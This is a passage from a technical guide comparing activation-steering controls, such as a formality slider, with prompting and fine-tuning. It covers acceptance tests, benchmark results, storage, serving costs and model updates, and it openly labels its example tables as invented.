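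### Effects over a long conversation

Tan et al., Fan et al. and McKenzie et al. all scored single answers, but people leave a tone setting on for a whole conversation. If the system adds the vector at every token, the vector is as strong in the thirtieth reply as in the first, but the text around it changes. Earlier formal replies give the model examples to imitate, which should strengthen the effect, while casual messages from the user push the model toward a casual tone.

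An experiment on self-correction suggests that text already in the conversation can offset part of a vector's effect, at least when the vector pushes the model off topic. McKenzie and colleagues kept the steering on and gave the model an on-topic opening to continue, equal in length to the text it wrote after correcting itself. They estimate that recent on-topic text accounts for about half of the quality of the corrected answers.

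The builder can measure drift by placing the same request at turns 1, 10 and 30 of otherwise identical conversations, with the slider fixed. Repeating the test with the slider at zero helps keep the builder from mistaking a change in the model's normal tone for a change in the control's effect. This test matters most for systems that steer only a few prompt tokens, because Bao and colleagues found that the effect faded over long prompts in small models.

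Another test checks whether moving the slider back to zero restores the model's normal behavior. The formal replies stay in the conversation, and the model may keep imitating them at α = 0. The builder steers ten replies, sets the slider to zero and compares the eleventh with the same turn in a conversation that was never steered. If the two differ, the user has to start a new chat to get the normal model back.

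### An acceptance test

Before release, the builder needs to know the share of requests on which the control changes the reply in the intended direction and the share on which it does the opposite. To measure this, the builder generates two replies to each request, one at the slider's normal position and one at the position being tested, and has raters compare them without knowing which is which.

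Two unsteered replies to the same request will differ in formality because the software picks tokens partly at random. Even if the vector did nothing, this randomness would make about half of the requests that changed seem to move in the wrong direction. The builder should generate several replies per request at each position, say five, and compare their averages. To measure how much replies differ by chance, the builder can compare two batches of unsteered replies to each request. If their averages rarely differ by more than 0.5 points, then 0.5 is a sensible minimum for counting a request as moved.

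The test requests should come from the topics and languages that the product will serve. English expresses formality mainly through wording, but German also requires a choice between the informal "du" and the formal "Sie" for "you". A vector built from English pairs may change the vocabulary without changing the pronoun, or mix both pronouns in one reply, which a German reader would see as an error. Native speakers need to rate these replies, and the test prompts should be requests that German users would write rather than translations.

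Here are invented results for the formality slider at position 100:

| Requests | Number | Moved the right way | No clear change | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English emails | 100 | 92% | 5% | 3% |
| English recipes | 100 | 84% | 10% | 6% |
| English coding questions | 100 | 48% | 34% | 18% |
| German emails | 100 | 56% | 11% | 33% |
| All | 400 | 70% | 15% | 15% |

The bottom row describes none of the groups well. If the company requires at least 80% of requests to move the right way and at most 5% to reverse in every group, coding questions and German emails clearly fail. Recipes exceed the second limit by one request in 100, which could easily be chance. English emails meet both limits, but with 3 reversals in 100 requests, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 8%. With the same 3% in 1,000 requests, that upper bound would fall to about 4%, so checking a 5% limit on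 reversals requires far more prompts per group than checking a limit on the average.

Repeating the table at position −100 and at the positions in between would show whether the control is as reliable on the casual side and whether the response to any request moves the wrong way from one position to the next. Rows for turns 10 and 30 cover long conversations. Measuring damage to the answers themselves requires the accuracy tests used to set the end stop, and measuring effects on refusal requires separate safety tests.

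With these results, the company could launch the slider for English emails once a larger sample confirms the 3%, and leave it out of the coding tool. For German, the company would have to build a new vector from German pairs and repeat the whole test, since a vector that fixes the pronouns could fail on other requests.

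## Comparing a steering control with a prompt

A steering control has to offer something that a good instruction doesn't. A formality slider can pass an acceptance test and still not be worth building, because the developer could have put "Use a formal tone" in the system prompt instead. That instruction takes a minute to write and works on both open and closed models, and anyone on the team can read and edit it.

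The comparison is fair only if the builder puts similar effort into both methods. Someone who tries dozens of strengths for a vector but only one wording for the prompt will probably underrate prompting.

### AxBench

Prompting clearly outperformed steering in the first large comparison. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested Gemma 2 2B and 9B at two layers each. For each layer, they drew 500 concepts from the labels of SAE features and tried to work each concept into replies to ordinary requests. For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote an instruction for each concept. For each steering method, the team tried 14 strengths on five requests, then scored the best strength on five others.

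A judge model rated every reply 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept, how relevant it was to the request and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

A reply rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. If any rating is zero, the whole score is zero, so a reply that praises the Golden Gate Bridge fluently but ignores the user's question scores zero.

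Prompting averaged 0.894, compared with 0.543 for the best steering method, a trained vector called ReFT-r1. Difference in means averaged 0.239 and SAE features 0.165. Prompting's average rose from about 0.71 on the 2B model to 1.07 on the 9B model, while difference in means stayed at 0.24.

The benchmark's concepts aren't much like the settings in a product. Wu and colleagues note that the SAE labels often describe particular tokens rather than high-level ideas, so the benchmark contains few traits like warmth or formality. *Steering LLMs?* adds that the prompting baseline can seem unfair because developers train these models to follow instructions. That training helps explain why prompting performs better, but a company choosing between the two methods has no reason to adjust for it.

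*Steering LLMs?* also found that SAE features had done badly partly because of poor labels. It relabeled them using the tags people give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. The relabeled features scored much higher but still scored below prompting. The paper calls feature steering "controlled damage" that makes a model less useful in production.

### Steering that imitates a prompt

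By 2026, some trained methods had overtaken prompting on AxBench. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) first measured how a prompt changes activations by running the same reply through a model with and without the instruction and subtracting one set of activations from the other. The instruction changed the activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others, whereas an ordinary steering vector makes the same change at every token.

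They therefore trained a version of steering that sets its own strength for each token:

h' = h + α · max(0, w·h + b) · v

If w·h + b is 0.9 at one token and −0.4 at the next, the system adds 0.9αv to the first token's activation and nothing to the second's. Training adjusts w, b and v until the steered activations resemble the prompted ones. The most successful version steers at every layer.

The table compares prompting with the best result from Heyman and Vandeputte and from the prompt-only vectors of Bao and colleagues. The prompting score also varies by layer because each layer has its own set of concepts.

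| Model and layer | Prompting | Steering | Steering method from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | 0.698 | 0.803 | Bao and colleagues |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 0.731 | 0.871 | Heyman and Vandeputte |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 0.905 | Bao and colleagues |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 1.120 | Heyman and Vandeputte |
| Qwen2.5-32B, layer 32 | 1.060 | 1.102 | Bao and colleagues |

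Steering scores higher in four of the five rows, though only by about 0.04 on a scale that goes up to 2 for the two larger models. Heyman and Vandeputte attribute their gains to stronger expression of the concept. On the 2B model, the replies also became noticeably less relevant to the request. Their method needs a prompt to imitate, so a builder still has to write one.

Other new steering methods still score below prompting on AxBench. In October 2026, *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* reported scores 75% to 151% above those of difference in means, but prompting still scored highest in its tests.

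### Broad traits and exact wording

Steering does much better on some kinds of request than on others. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, built a benchmark called SteerEval that separates them. It covers three domains at three levels of detail, as in these examples:

| Domain | Level 1: what to express | Level 2: how to express it | Level 3: exact wording |
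|---|---|---|---|
| Language features | More redundancy | Rephrase each point immediately | Include "(i.e.," |
| Sentiment | High enthusiasm | Celebratory emphasis | Include "hooray" |
| Personality | Autonomy | Self-directed choice | Include "self-authored" |

Each domain has eight concepts per level, which makes 72 in total. Each concept has 70 questions for training, 5 for choosing the steering strength, and 30 for testing. A language model wrote the questions and reworded them so they wouldn't hint at the concept. Human annotators checked the data.

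Xu and colleagues tested Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4.1-mini rated concept, relevance and fluency from 0 to 4, and the overall score is again a harmonic mean. On Gemma, a plain instruction scored 3.10. RePS, the vectors trained on preferences between two replies, scored 2.56, and difference in means scored 1.98. Averaging the scores for the three domains at each level shows where steering falls behind:

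| Method on Gemma 2 9B | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 | 3.10 |
| RePS | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 | 2.56 |
| Difference in means | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 | 1.98 |
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 | 0.81 |

Both kinds of vector match the instruction on broad traits, but difference in means does no better than the unsteered model on exact wording. The pattern is the same on the other two models, Qwen and Llama. RePS and the plain instruction score within 0.04 points of each other at level 1, but at level 3 RePS scores about 1.0 on both models, while the instruction scores 3.11 on Qwen and 2.72 on Llama.

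A possible reason is that one "hooray" barely changes the average when builders compute a vector by averaging activations over a 200-token reply. Even a vector that did promote the word would promote it at every token, whereas a user can write a prompt that asks for it once, at the end. If the vector gave "hooray" the same small chance at each of 200 positions, that chance would have to be about 1.5% for the word to appear at least once in 95% of replies, and the average reply would then contain it three times.

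Steering works best on broad traits, so it suits a tone slider. But the same product will often have exact requirements too, such as a fixed sign-off or the German "Sie", and these should go in the prompt.

Examples can also improve the prompt. When Xu and colleagues added three contrast pairs to the instruction, the prompt's level 1 score rose from 2.75 to 3.08 on Qwen and from 2.85 to 3.33 on Llama, both well above RePS. On Gemma it rose only to 3.02, the same as RePS. Anyone who has written contrast pairs for a vector can try a few of them in a prompt first.

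SteerEval has limits that matter for a product. It tests one concept at a time in single replies, and a language model rates every reply. Xu and colleagues also don't claim to have found the best settings for every vector, especially at levels 2 and 3.

### Auto Steer against a simple instruction

*Mind the Performance Gap* (February 2026) tested steering as sold to developers, comparing Goodfire's Auto Steer at its default strength with an instruction that only stated the desired behavior. It covered 14 behaviors, including being funny, concise, empathetic and misleading. Two Llama models answered 171 MMLU questions, three from each of the benchmark's 57 subjects, and reasoned in writing before choosing an answer. GPT-4o-mini rated behavior and coherence out of 5.

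| Model | Measure | No instruction | Instruction | Auto Steer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Behavior | 2.78 | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Coherence | 4.57 | 4.62 | 2.24 | 2.52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy | 64% | 66% | 46% | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Behavior | 3.09 | 3.11 | 3.57 | 3.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Coherence | 4.95 | 4.95 | 3.89 | 4.41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Accuracy | 86% | 87% | 73% | 79% |

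Auto Steer changed behavior more than the instruction did, but it lowered accuracy by 20 points on the smaller model and 13 on the larger one. Part of the drop came from replies that didn't give an answer in the required form, which the test counted as wrong. The drop also varied with the behavior. On the 8B model, accuracy was 61% when steering towards conciseness, 32% towards humor and 25% towards an educational style.

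The instruction was a weak baseline for behavior, raising the score by only 0.20 on the smaller model and 0.02 on the larger one. Exam questions already draw out some of the behaviors, such as professionalism, which scored 4.9 without any instruction. A more detailed prompt might have raised the scores for the others.

On the 8B model, combining Auto Steer with the instruction changed behavior the most and recovered some of the lost accuracy. On the 70B model, the combination changed behavior less than Auto Steer alone. On both models, accuracy stayed well below its level with the instruction alone.

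The test covers one steering method, one strength and one model family. A builder who had calibrated the control would probably have rejected the default strength, so the results are better evidence against that default than against steering in general.

### Comparisons at equal coherence

Heyman and Vandeputte avoided this problem by adjusting the steering strength until the steered replies were as coherent as the prompted ones. They then compared how strongly each set of replies showed evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts). The scores are averages over these three traits, on a scale from 0 to 100.

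| Model | Prompting | Difference in means, one layer | Imitating the prompt, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 91.5 | 28.9 | 92.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.7 | 30.2 | 96.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.6 | 34.8 | 83.9 |

The trained method beats prompting on all three models, but by a clear margin only on Qwen. The simplest vector, which most builders would try first, scores less than half as high as the prompt. Nobody would want these three traits in a product, and the ranking could differ for more useful traits such as warmth or formality.

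*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* reports that its method beat prompting on more useful goals: truthfulness, Big Five personality traits and emotion. This held for all three models it tested. The paper suggests that explicit instructions are particularly effective for controlling the topic, which would explain why prompting still led on AxBench. Instructions may help less with truthfulness because telling a model to be truthful doesn't identify which of the claims it learned are false.

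Prompts can reduce accuracy too. When Bao and colleagues used instructions to insert unrelated concepts into solutions to math problems, accuracy fell by 18 points on Gemma 2 2B and by 4 on Qwen2.5-32B, less than with their prompt-only vectors. A builder should therefore measure the accuracy of the prompted model as well as the steered one.

### Fine gradation

The main argument for a steering slider is that users can set it anywhere between two extremes. In 2024, Goodfire argued that prompting often forces binary choices, while steering allows many degrees, and supported this with a chart of average reply length at different strengths of a conciseness feature. The chart is evidence that steering can be gradual, but it doesn't rule out gradual control through prompts. A developer can also prompt for intermediate degrees, such as "about 80 words" or "a slightly more formal tone".

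Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Dosing*, give better evidence that steering can adjust a trait by degrees. The user requests a trait score of 20, 40, 60 or 80 out of 100, and a lookup gives the steering strength that should produce it. They built the lookup by measuring the trait at many strengths on ten questions, then tested it on ten others. For sycophancy on Qwen3-8B, the replies at those four settings scored 13, 37, 56 and 81 on average. When the model was asked to agree that modern architecture lacks charm, its reply at 20 described the question as "a nuanced one", while its reply at 80 began "Oh, absolutely!"

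Across seven traits and three models, the average error was 4.7 to 6.2 points, counting only the targets the method could reach. Out of 28 targets per model, it could reach 22 on Llama, 20 on Qwen and 14 on Gemma. For optimism, only one of the four levels was reachable on any model. Jin and colleagues used only positive strengths, so they couldn't go below the unsteered model's score. The targets are average scores, and single replies can land well away from them.

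Their main comparisons are with other steering methods, so they don't establish that a set of graded instructions would do worse. A slider can also choose between written prompts. Here is an invented example for formality, with scores from raters:

| Slider position | Instruction that the product adds | Formality score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 1.0 |
| 25 | "Be slightly more formal than usual." | 1.7 |
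| 50 | "Write formally." | 2.6 |
| 75 | "Write very formally." | 2.7 |
| 100 | "Write like an official letter." | 3.6 |

Positions 50 and 75 are nearly the same, so the developer would reword one of them and test again. A vector needs the same kind of calibration, but prompts work on closed models, and a colleague can see what every position does. The model can also make sensible exceptions, such as leaving code alone. But each new wording can bring other changes. "Like an official letter" may add a salutation and a reference number as well as formality.

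A provider can even make a continuous slider from a single instruction. For each token, the system runs the model once with the instruction and once without it, then mixes the two sets of probabilities. *DIAL* (2026) gives the rule, which is called classifier-free guidance:

p_mixed ∝ p_without^(1−α) · p_with^α

The symbol ∝ means that the system rescales the results so that they add up to one. At α = 0 the instruction has no effect, α = 1 is ordinary prompting, and higher values exaggerate the instruction. Take the two-word vocabulary from the soup example, and suppose "Be enthusiastic" raises the probability of "delicious" from 38% to 80%:

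| α | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "delicious" | 38% | 61% | 80% | 91% | 96% |

This slider also has a limited working range, because coherence declined above α = 2 in *DIAL*'s tests. It also requires two runs of the model for every token. *DIAL* avoids the second run by training a small steering module to reproduce the mixed probabilities at levels from 0.5 to 2. Concept scores rose steadily across that range. The module changes the model's activations but takes the text of the instruction as input, so a user could type "Keep it short" and then set how strictly the model should follow it, without anyone building a vector for brevity.

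### Saving context

Unlike a prompt, a steering vector takes up none of the context, the text that a model can process at once. This advantage is small for a tone setting, because a 30-token instruction makes up only 1% of a 3,000-token conversation. A vector saves more context when it replaces a prompt with examples, since three sample replies of 300 tokens each would add 900 tokens.

Keeping the setting out of the text also seems to make it harder for other text to override, which may matter more. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes how an instruction at the start of the context influences later tokens through attention. Other text, including text that contradicts the instruction, can influence them in the same way. Bao and colleagues tested this with requests that told the model to avoid the concept it was supposed to include. Prompting held up worst, and vectors added at every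 token held up best.

Whether that resistance is welcome depends on who set the control. A developer may want a brand voice to persist even when a user asks the model to drop it. But users who set a slider to formal and later type "just give me the casual version" expect a casual reply, and a strong vector would keep making the reply more formal. The new message would override a prompt instruction more easily. If no one makes such a request, it isn't clear that a prompt instruction would fade faster than a vector over a long conversation.

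### Preferences that are hard to describe

Some people recognize the tone they want but can't describe it. A builder could compute a steering vector from their choices between pairs of replies, or put the same replies into a prompt as examples. Xu and colleagues tried prompts with up to 16 examples and found that, for broad traits, the first few often brought most of the improvement. For exact wording, extra examples helped less and sometimes made the results worse.

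A slider also helps these users by letting them adjust it until a reply sounds right, whether it controls activation steering or switches between written prompts. A user study with a prompting baseline is needed to find out whether steering gets people closer to what they want.

### Using a prompt and a vector together

Goodfire presented steering as an addition to a carefully written system prompt when more prompt writing no longer helps. Heyman and Vandeputte's formatting tests support this better than the Auto Steer results do. The researchers measured how often four models followed 12 types of instruction with rules that a program can check. The steering results here come from their single-layer version of steering.

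| Model | Prompt alone | Steering alone | Both | Coherence, prompt alone | Coherence, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 72.5% | 62.8% | 89.8% | 84.6 | 82.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 66.8% | 54.9% | 83.2% | 88.6 | 84.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 61.8% | 62.7% | 85.5% | 81.5 | 75.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.7% | 66.1% | 93.1% | 94.8 | 94.6 |

Combining steering with a prompt beat the prompt alone on every model, but lowered coherence by 0.2 to 6 points. Steering alone was at a disadvantage because five of the 12 instruction types need a specific value, such as the number of sections, which a single vector can't convey. When the two are combined, the prompt can supply the value while the vector makes the model more likely to comply. *DIAL* also reports that adding its steering to a prompt improved compliance with checkable instructions.

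A product could divide the work in a similar way, with the system prompt stating exact requirements and a slider setting the strength of a broad trait. The developer then has to calibrate the slider with that prompt in place. If "Write formally" already moves the activations 1.5 units along the formality direction, a slider with a maximum of 4 can move them 5.5 units in total, which is further than the developer tested without the prompt.

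## Comparing a steering control with fine-tuning, and the cost of running each

Like a steering vector, fine-tuning keeps a setting out of the context. It can also teach a model more than a push along one direction can. Full fine-tuning continues training on new examples and may change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a smaller version that leaves the original weights alone and trains two thin tables of numbers, A and B, beside each chosen weight matrix W. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, write the methods in the same form, which makes the difference easy to see:

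LoRA: Wh + BAh

Steering: Wh + αv

LoRA's extra term depends on the activation h. For example, let A be the row (1, 0, 0) and B the column (0, 2, 0). For the activation (1.0, 0.5, −0.2), multiplying by A gives the first number, 1.0, and LoRA adds (0, 2, 0). For an activation that starts with 0.1, LoRA adds (0, 0.2, 0). A steering vector of (0, 1, 0) at strength 2 adds (0, 2, 0) to both activations. The number of rows in A is the LoRA's rank, which is 1 here and often 16 in practice.

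### Head-to-head results

*Why Steering Works* trained a vector, a LoRA and one complete weight matrix at a single layer of Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B. The table gives the overall AxBench score, from 0 to 2, on ten concepts. The columns compare RePS with SPLIT, the paper's training method, which is also meant to keep the replies coherent.

| Trained part | Gemma, RePS | Gemma, SPLIT | Qwen, RePS | Qwen, SPLIT |
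|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.64 | 1.65 |
| LoRA | 1.65 | 1.64 | 1.40 | 1.64 |
| One weight matrix | 1.64 | 1.62 | 1.42 | 1.43 |

A trained vector does about as well as fine-tuning the weights, and better on Qwen. A vector computed without training, by difference in means, scores only 1.06 on Gemma and 1.00 on Qwen, so training matters more than whether it changes a vector or the weights. A LoRA spread over many layers might do better than the single-layer LoRA in this comparison.

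Perin and colleagues compared difference-in-means steering with two methods that need fine-tuned models. A task vector is the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning on a trait. Contrastive weight steering, from *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, fine-tunes one copy of the model towards a behavior and another towards its opposite, then subtracts one set of weight changes from the other. The scores for each trait run from 0 to 100:

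| Model and trait | Steering | Task vector | Contrastive weight steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, evil | 14 | 96 | 91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, sycophancy | 64 | 90 | 87 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, evil | 9 | 74 | 66 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, sycophancy | 90 | 60 | 91 |

Fine-tuning produced the malicious behavior that the simple vector mostly failed to produce, but it also risked seriously damaging the model. When Perin and colleagues used contrastive weight steering to reduce hallucination in Llama, its accuracy on math word problems fell from 77% to 0.3%, while activation steering left it at 77%. A company that fine-tunes for tone therefore needs the same accuracy tests as one that steers. It also needs safety tests, because fine-tuning can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

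### Data needed and depth of change

Steering can beat LoRA when there are few examples. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) gave both methods the same number of examples to make Llama 3.1 8B more truthful. Its steering method, which acts on part of the attention calculation, was substantially more effective at every number tested. LoRA also lost more general ability as the number of examples grew.

But changing weights can also work with a small data set. In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) trained just 1,398 weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, the small model prone to getting stuck in loops, on 50 examples. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, rose from about 15% to 40%, and the training took two minutes on one GPU (the type of chip that runs these models). With 7,111 examples, accuracy reached 43%. A rank-16 LoRA did about the same, at 41%.

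Much of this gain came from ability the model already had, since the unedited model scored 41% with its step-by-step thinking mode switched off. The edit made the thinking mode usable but added little reasoning ability. A formality control likewise needs to add little, because a chat model can already write formally.

Steering vectors are less effective at teaching a model new material. In tests on image models, *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) found that they could match gains from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. They did worse at teaching a model to draw six fictional people it had never seen, recovering 68% to 83% of the improvement in likeness that LoRAs had produced. A similar task for a language model might be learning a company's product catalog, which a builder would do better to put in the prompt or teach by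 fine-tuning.

More elaborate steering narrows the gap. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) trained small modules that adjust the activations depending on the input. Average accuracy came within 0.2% to 0.9% of full fine-tuning, with 0.04% as many trained parameters. In a model with 8 billion parameters, that is 3.2 million, about 780 times as many as in a single vector of width 4,096. The result therefore shows what steering can do in general, but is only weak evidence about a slider with one fixed vector. Training weights and activations together did better still, by up to 3.8%.

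### Weight edits that amount to steering

A provider can store a constant steering vector in a layer's bias, the list of numbers that many layers add after multiplying by a weight matrix:

Wh + b + αv = Wh + (b + αv)

The model then needs no extra step while it runs, which suits a permanent house style.

Syed found that a weight edit can act like a steering vector. The linear layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B have no bias terms, but a few of their inputs hardly vary. One stays near 2.24. If training adds (0, 0.1, 0) to the weights that multiply this input, the layer's output shifts by roughly (0, 0.22, 0) at every token, just as it would if a steering vector were added. To check this, Syed trained only the weights attached to four such inputs, then replaced the edit with three fixed vectors. On 96 math problems, the model scored 46% with the vectors, 43% with the edited weights and 11.5% with neither.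 The match wasn't exact, since the vectors stopped slightly fewer loops than the edit did.

Astra's better-known edit of the same model depends more on the input. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, asked GPT-6 Astra to make the model better at math without training it. According to Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, Astra computed a looping direction u as the difference in means over just four pairs of short texts. It then edited 64 columns of a weight matrix in each of two layers. Each column w is a vector that the layer can add to the residual stream, and Astra replaced it with

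w' = w − 6(u · w)u

Let the looping direction u be (0, 1, 0) and the column w be (0.3, 0.2, 0.1). The column pushes 0.2 units towards looping. The edit changes it to (0.3, −1.0, 0.1), so it now pushes 1.0 unit away from looping, five times as much as it pushed towards it before. How much of each column the layer adds still depends on the current activation.

Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and the share of answers that hit the length limit fell from 93% to 33%. In Astra's own tests on training problems, a random direction raised accuracy only from about 9% to 12.5%, while the final edit reached 55%. Astra spent 15 minutes finding the direction and about eight hours choosing the columns and strength. Barry replaced the long search with a standard optimization method that took minutes, changed one-eighth as many weights, and reached about the same accuracy.

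Takehi and colleagues presented the result as evidence that a language model can read and write another network's weights. ZhiW, who showed that the edit was equivalent to steering, replied that Astra had followed a standard steering recipe. The two accounts are compatible, since Astra changed the stored weights and those weights steer the model. Training the part that sets the steering strength improved the result further. Because the edit is equivalent to steering, a provider can also choose where to put a control it has already tested. Perin and colleagues turned ordinary steering vectors into lasting weight edits, which produced stronger trait scores than steering in five of six cases.

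### Gradation and reversal

Fine-tuning can also have a slider, which multiplies the weight change by a strength m. With a LoRA, the output becomes Wh + mBAh. *Why Steering Works* reports similar curves for vectors, LoRAs and weight changes as the strength varies. The target trait rose almost linearly near zero and then leveled off, while answer quality peaked near zero and fell on both sides.

Syed's results include a weight edit at several strengths. Syed added a larger edit, of 139,750 weights, to Astra's version of the model and allowed up to 32,768 tokens per answer:

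| Strength of Syed's edit | Finished and correct | Hit the length limit | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.1% | 32.0% | 21,966 |
| 0.25 | 59.8% | 20.9% | 17,483 |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 8.2% | 11,523 |
| 1 | 49.7% | 0.5% | 4,382 |

Half strength worked best. At full strength almost every answer finished, but the model often stopped before it had worked out the problem.

Steering, LoRA and full fine-tuning are all reversible if the provider keeps the original weights. Setting the steering strength α to zero turns steering off for one user, starting with the next token. A LoRA that the server stores separately can be switched on or off for each request, but once the provider merges it into the weights, it applies to every user. Undoing full fine-tuning requires reloading the original model, which is impractical each time a user moves a slider.

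### Vectors used during training

Developers can also add a steering vector during fine-tuning and remove it afterward. In its work on persona vectors, Anthropic used this method to keep a model from learning an unwanted trait. Suppose a company has useful training replies that are two units further along the sycophancy direction than the model's own. Ordinary fine-tuning would change the weights to supply those two units. If a vector supplies them during training, there is less pressure on the weights to change in that direction. The company then removes the vector, ideally leaving a model that has learned what was useful in the replies without becoming more sycophantic.

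This works only if the vector isolates the trait. If the sycophancy vector also makes replies longer, the model may learn during training to compensate by writing less, and its replies will be too short once the vector is removed.

Training can also make a wanted trait permanent. *VSPO* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) built vectors for traits such as verbosity and expert-level explanation from 200 contrast pairs each. During reinforcement learning, the model answered each question at several steering strengths, for example −0.3, −0.15, 0, 0.15 and 0.3. Each answer received a reward for being correct plus a bonus proportional to its strength. If a correct answer gets 1 and the bonus is half the strength, a correct answer at 0.3 gets 1.15, a correct one at zero gets 1, and a wrong one at 0.3 gets 0.15. Training then changed the weights so that the model would produce the better-rewarded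 answers without steering.

Zhang and colleagues report that the method controls the traits better than several other training methods, with equal or higher accuracy. However, the bonus depends on the steering strength applied, so an answer gets it even if steering pushed that answer in the wrong direction. The finished model has no slider, so the method suits a company that has chosen one style for all users.

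### Storage for one user

Storage is where the methods differ most. Each number in a 16-bit format takes two bytes, so a vector of width 4,096 takes 4,096 × 2 = 8,192 bytes, or 8 KB. A rank-16 LoRA on a square matrix of that width has two tables of 4,096 × 16 numbers. On 64 such matrices it takes

64 × 2 × 4,096 × 16 × 2 bytes ≈ 17 MB

which is about 2,000 times as much as the vector.

| Stored for each user | One user | One million users |
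|---|---|---|
| A position on a shared slider | 2 bytes | 2 MB |
| A personal vector at one layer | 8 KB | 8 GB |
| A personal rank-16 LoRA on 64 matrices | 17 MB | 17 TB |
| A personal copy of an 8-billion-weight model | 16 GB | 16,000 TB |

The ratio depends on the design. Storing one vector for each of 32 layers takes 262 KB, which makes the LoRA only 64 times as large. A rank-1 LoRA on one matrix takes 16 KB. The first row matters more for an ordinary tone control, because all users can share one formality vector and the provider stores only each user's setting. Personal vectors are useful when people's preferences differ in direction as well as degree.

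### Serving users with different settings

Suppose Ana has set formality to 50, Ben has left the control off, and Chen has a personal vector. Each request includes the name of a vector and a slider position. The server looks up the vector, converts the position to a strength, and checks that strength against the limit. Because the server stores the vectors, users don't have to send a vector's 4,096 numbers with each request. Storing 10,000 vectors takes 82 MB of memory.

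Next, the server puts the three requests in one batch. It reads all the model's weights from memory to produce each token, and *ShuntServe* (2026) explains that requests in a batch share each read. Servers also use continuous batching, which lets a finished request leave and a waiting one join after any token. *GAUSS* (2026) describes how this keeps the places of finished short requests from sitting idle while a long one runs.

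Inside the model, the batch is a table with one row of 4,096 numbers for each token that the server is processing. At the chosen layer, the server adds a second table of the same shape:

| Row | Setting | What the server adds |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Shared formality vector, strength 2 | 2 · v(formal) |
| Ben | Off | 0 |
| Chen | Personal vector, strength 1.5 | 1.5 · v(Chen) |

All three still share the same weights, so different vectors don't require separate batches. When a request leaves the batch, the server has to remove its vector, or the next user in that row will get the previous user's tone.

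Steering vectors and LoRAs both add very little arithmetic. A model with 8 billion weights does roughly 8 billion multiplications per token. A vector adds 4,096, and the example LoRA adds about 8.4 million, or 0.1%. For 32 users with different LoRAs, the server also has to read 537 MB of extra weights at each step, or about 3% of the model's 16 GB. Thirty-two vectors take 262 KB. Fully fine-tuned personal models are far more expensive to run, because the server has to read a separate full set of weights for each user instead of one set shared by all.

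The software used for steering can slow a model much more than the extra arithmetic does. Researchers often steer with general-purpose code that interrupts the model at one layer, while companies serve models with optimized programs such as vLLM. In one test without steering, *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured 20.5 times as much output per second from vLLM as from standard Hugging Face code running batches of 32. A provider that had to give up its optimized software to offer steering could therefore lose most of its capacity. It should build steering into that software and measure speed with steering off, with one shared vector, and with many different vectors. For a fixed preset, the provider can avoid the problem by storing the vector in the model's weights.

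### When the user moves the slider

Steering changes some of the results that the model saves for attention to reuse. In Qwen3-8B, a vector added after layer 15 affects the saved results only in layers 16 to 36. If Ana moves the slider from 50 to 100 after 3,000 tokens, the results those 21 layers saved for the earlier tokens still reflect the old strength.

The provider can keep the old results and apply the new strength only to new tokens. The change takes effect immediately, but Ana's next reply will draw on a conversation processed at the old setting, so position 100 may have a weaker effect than it did in the acceptance test. Alternatively, the server can reprocess the whole conversation at the new strength, which gives a consistent result after a delay. A compromise is to save the activations at layer 15, about 25 MB for 3,000 tokens, and rerun only the later layers.

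Changing a LoRA causes the same problem from the first layer it affects. Rewriting an instruction at the start of the prompt also causes it, but adding a new one at the end leaves the earlier results valid.

Many users of one app share a system prompt, so a server can process that prompt once and reuse the saved results for all of them. If steering applies to the system prompt, each strength needs its own saved results for the layers after the steering point. Five presets need five versions, and a continuous slider could need a hundred. A builder who has tested the control with steering that starts after the system prompt can keep one version for everyone.

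### After a model update

A steering vector works only with the activations it came from. If the new model has a different width, the server can't add the old vector. If the width is the same but the company trained the new model from scratch, the numbers in its activations won't mean the same thing. The second number in the toy activation might have tracked formality in the old model and reply length in the new one, so the old formality vector would make replies longer.

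A steering vector may remain mostly usable after a light update to the same model. The builder can try the old vector first, but needs to retest the end stop and the share of reversed requests because both may have changed. A LoRA is similarly tied to its original weights. A text instruction can be used with any model, though its effect may differ.

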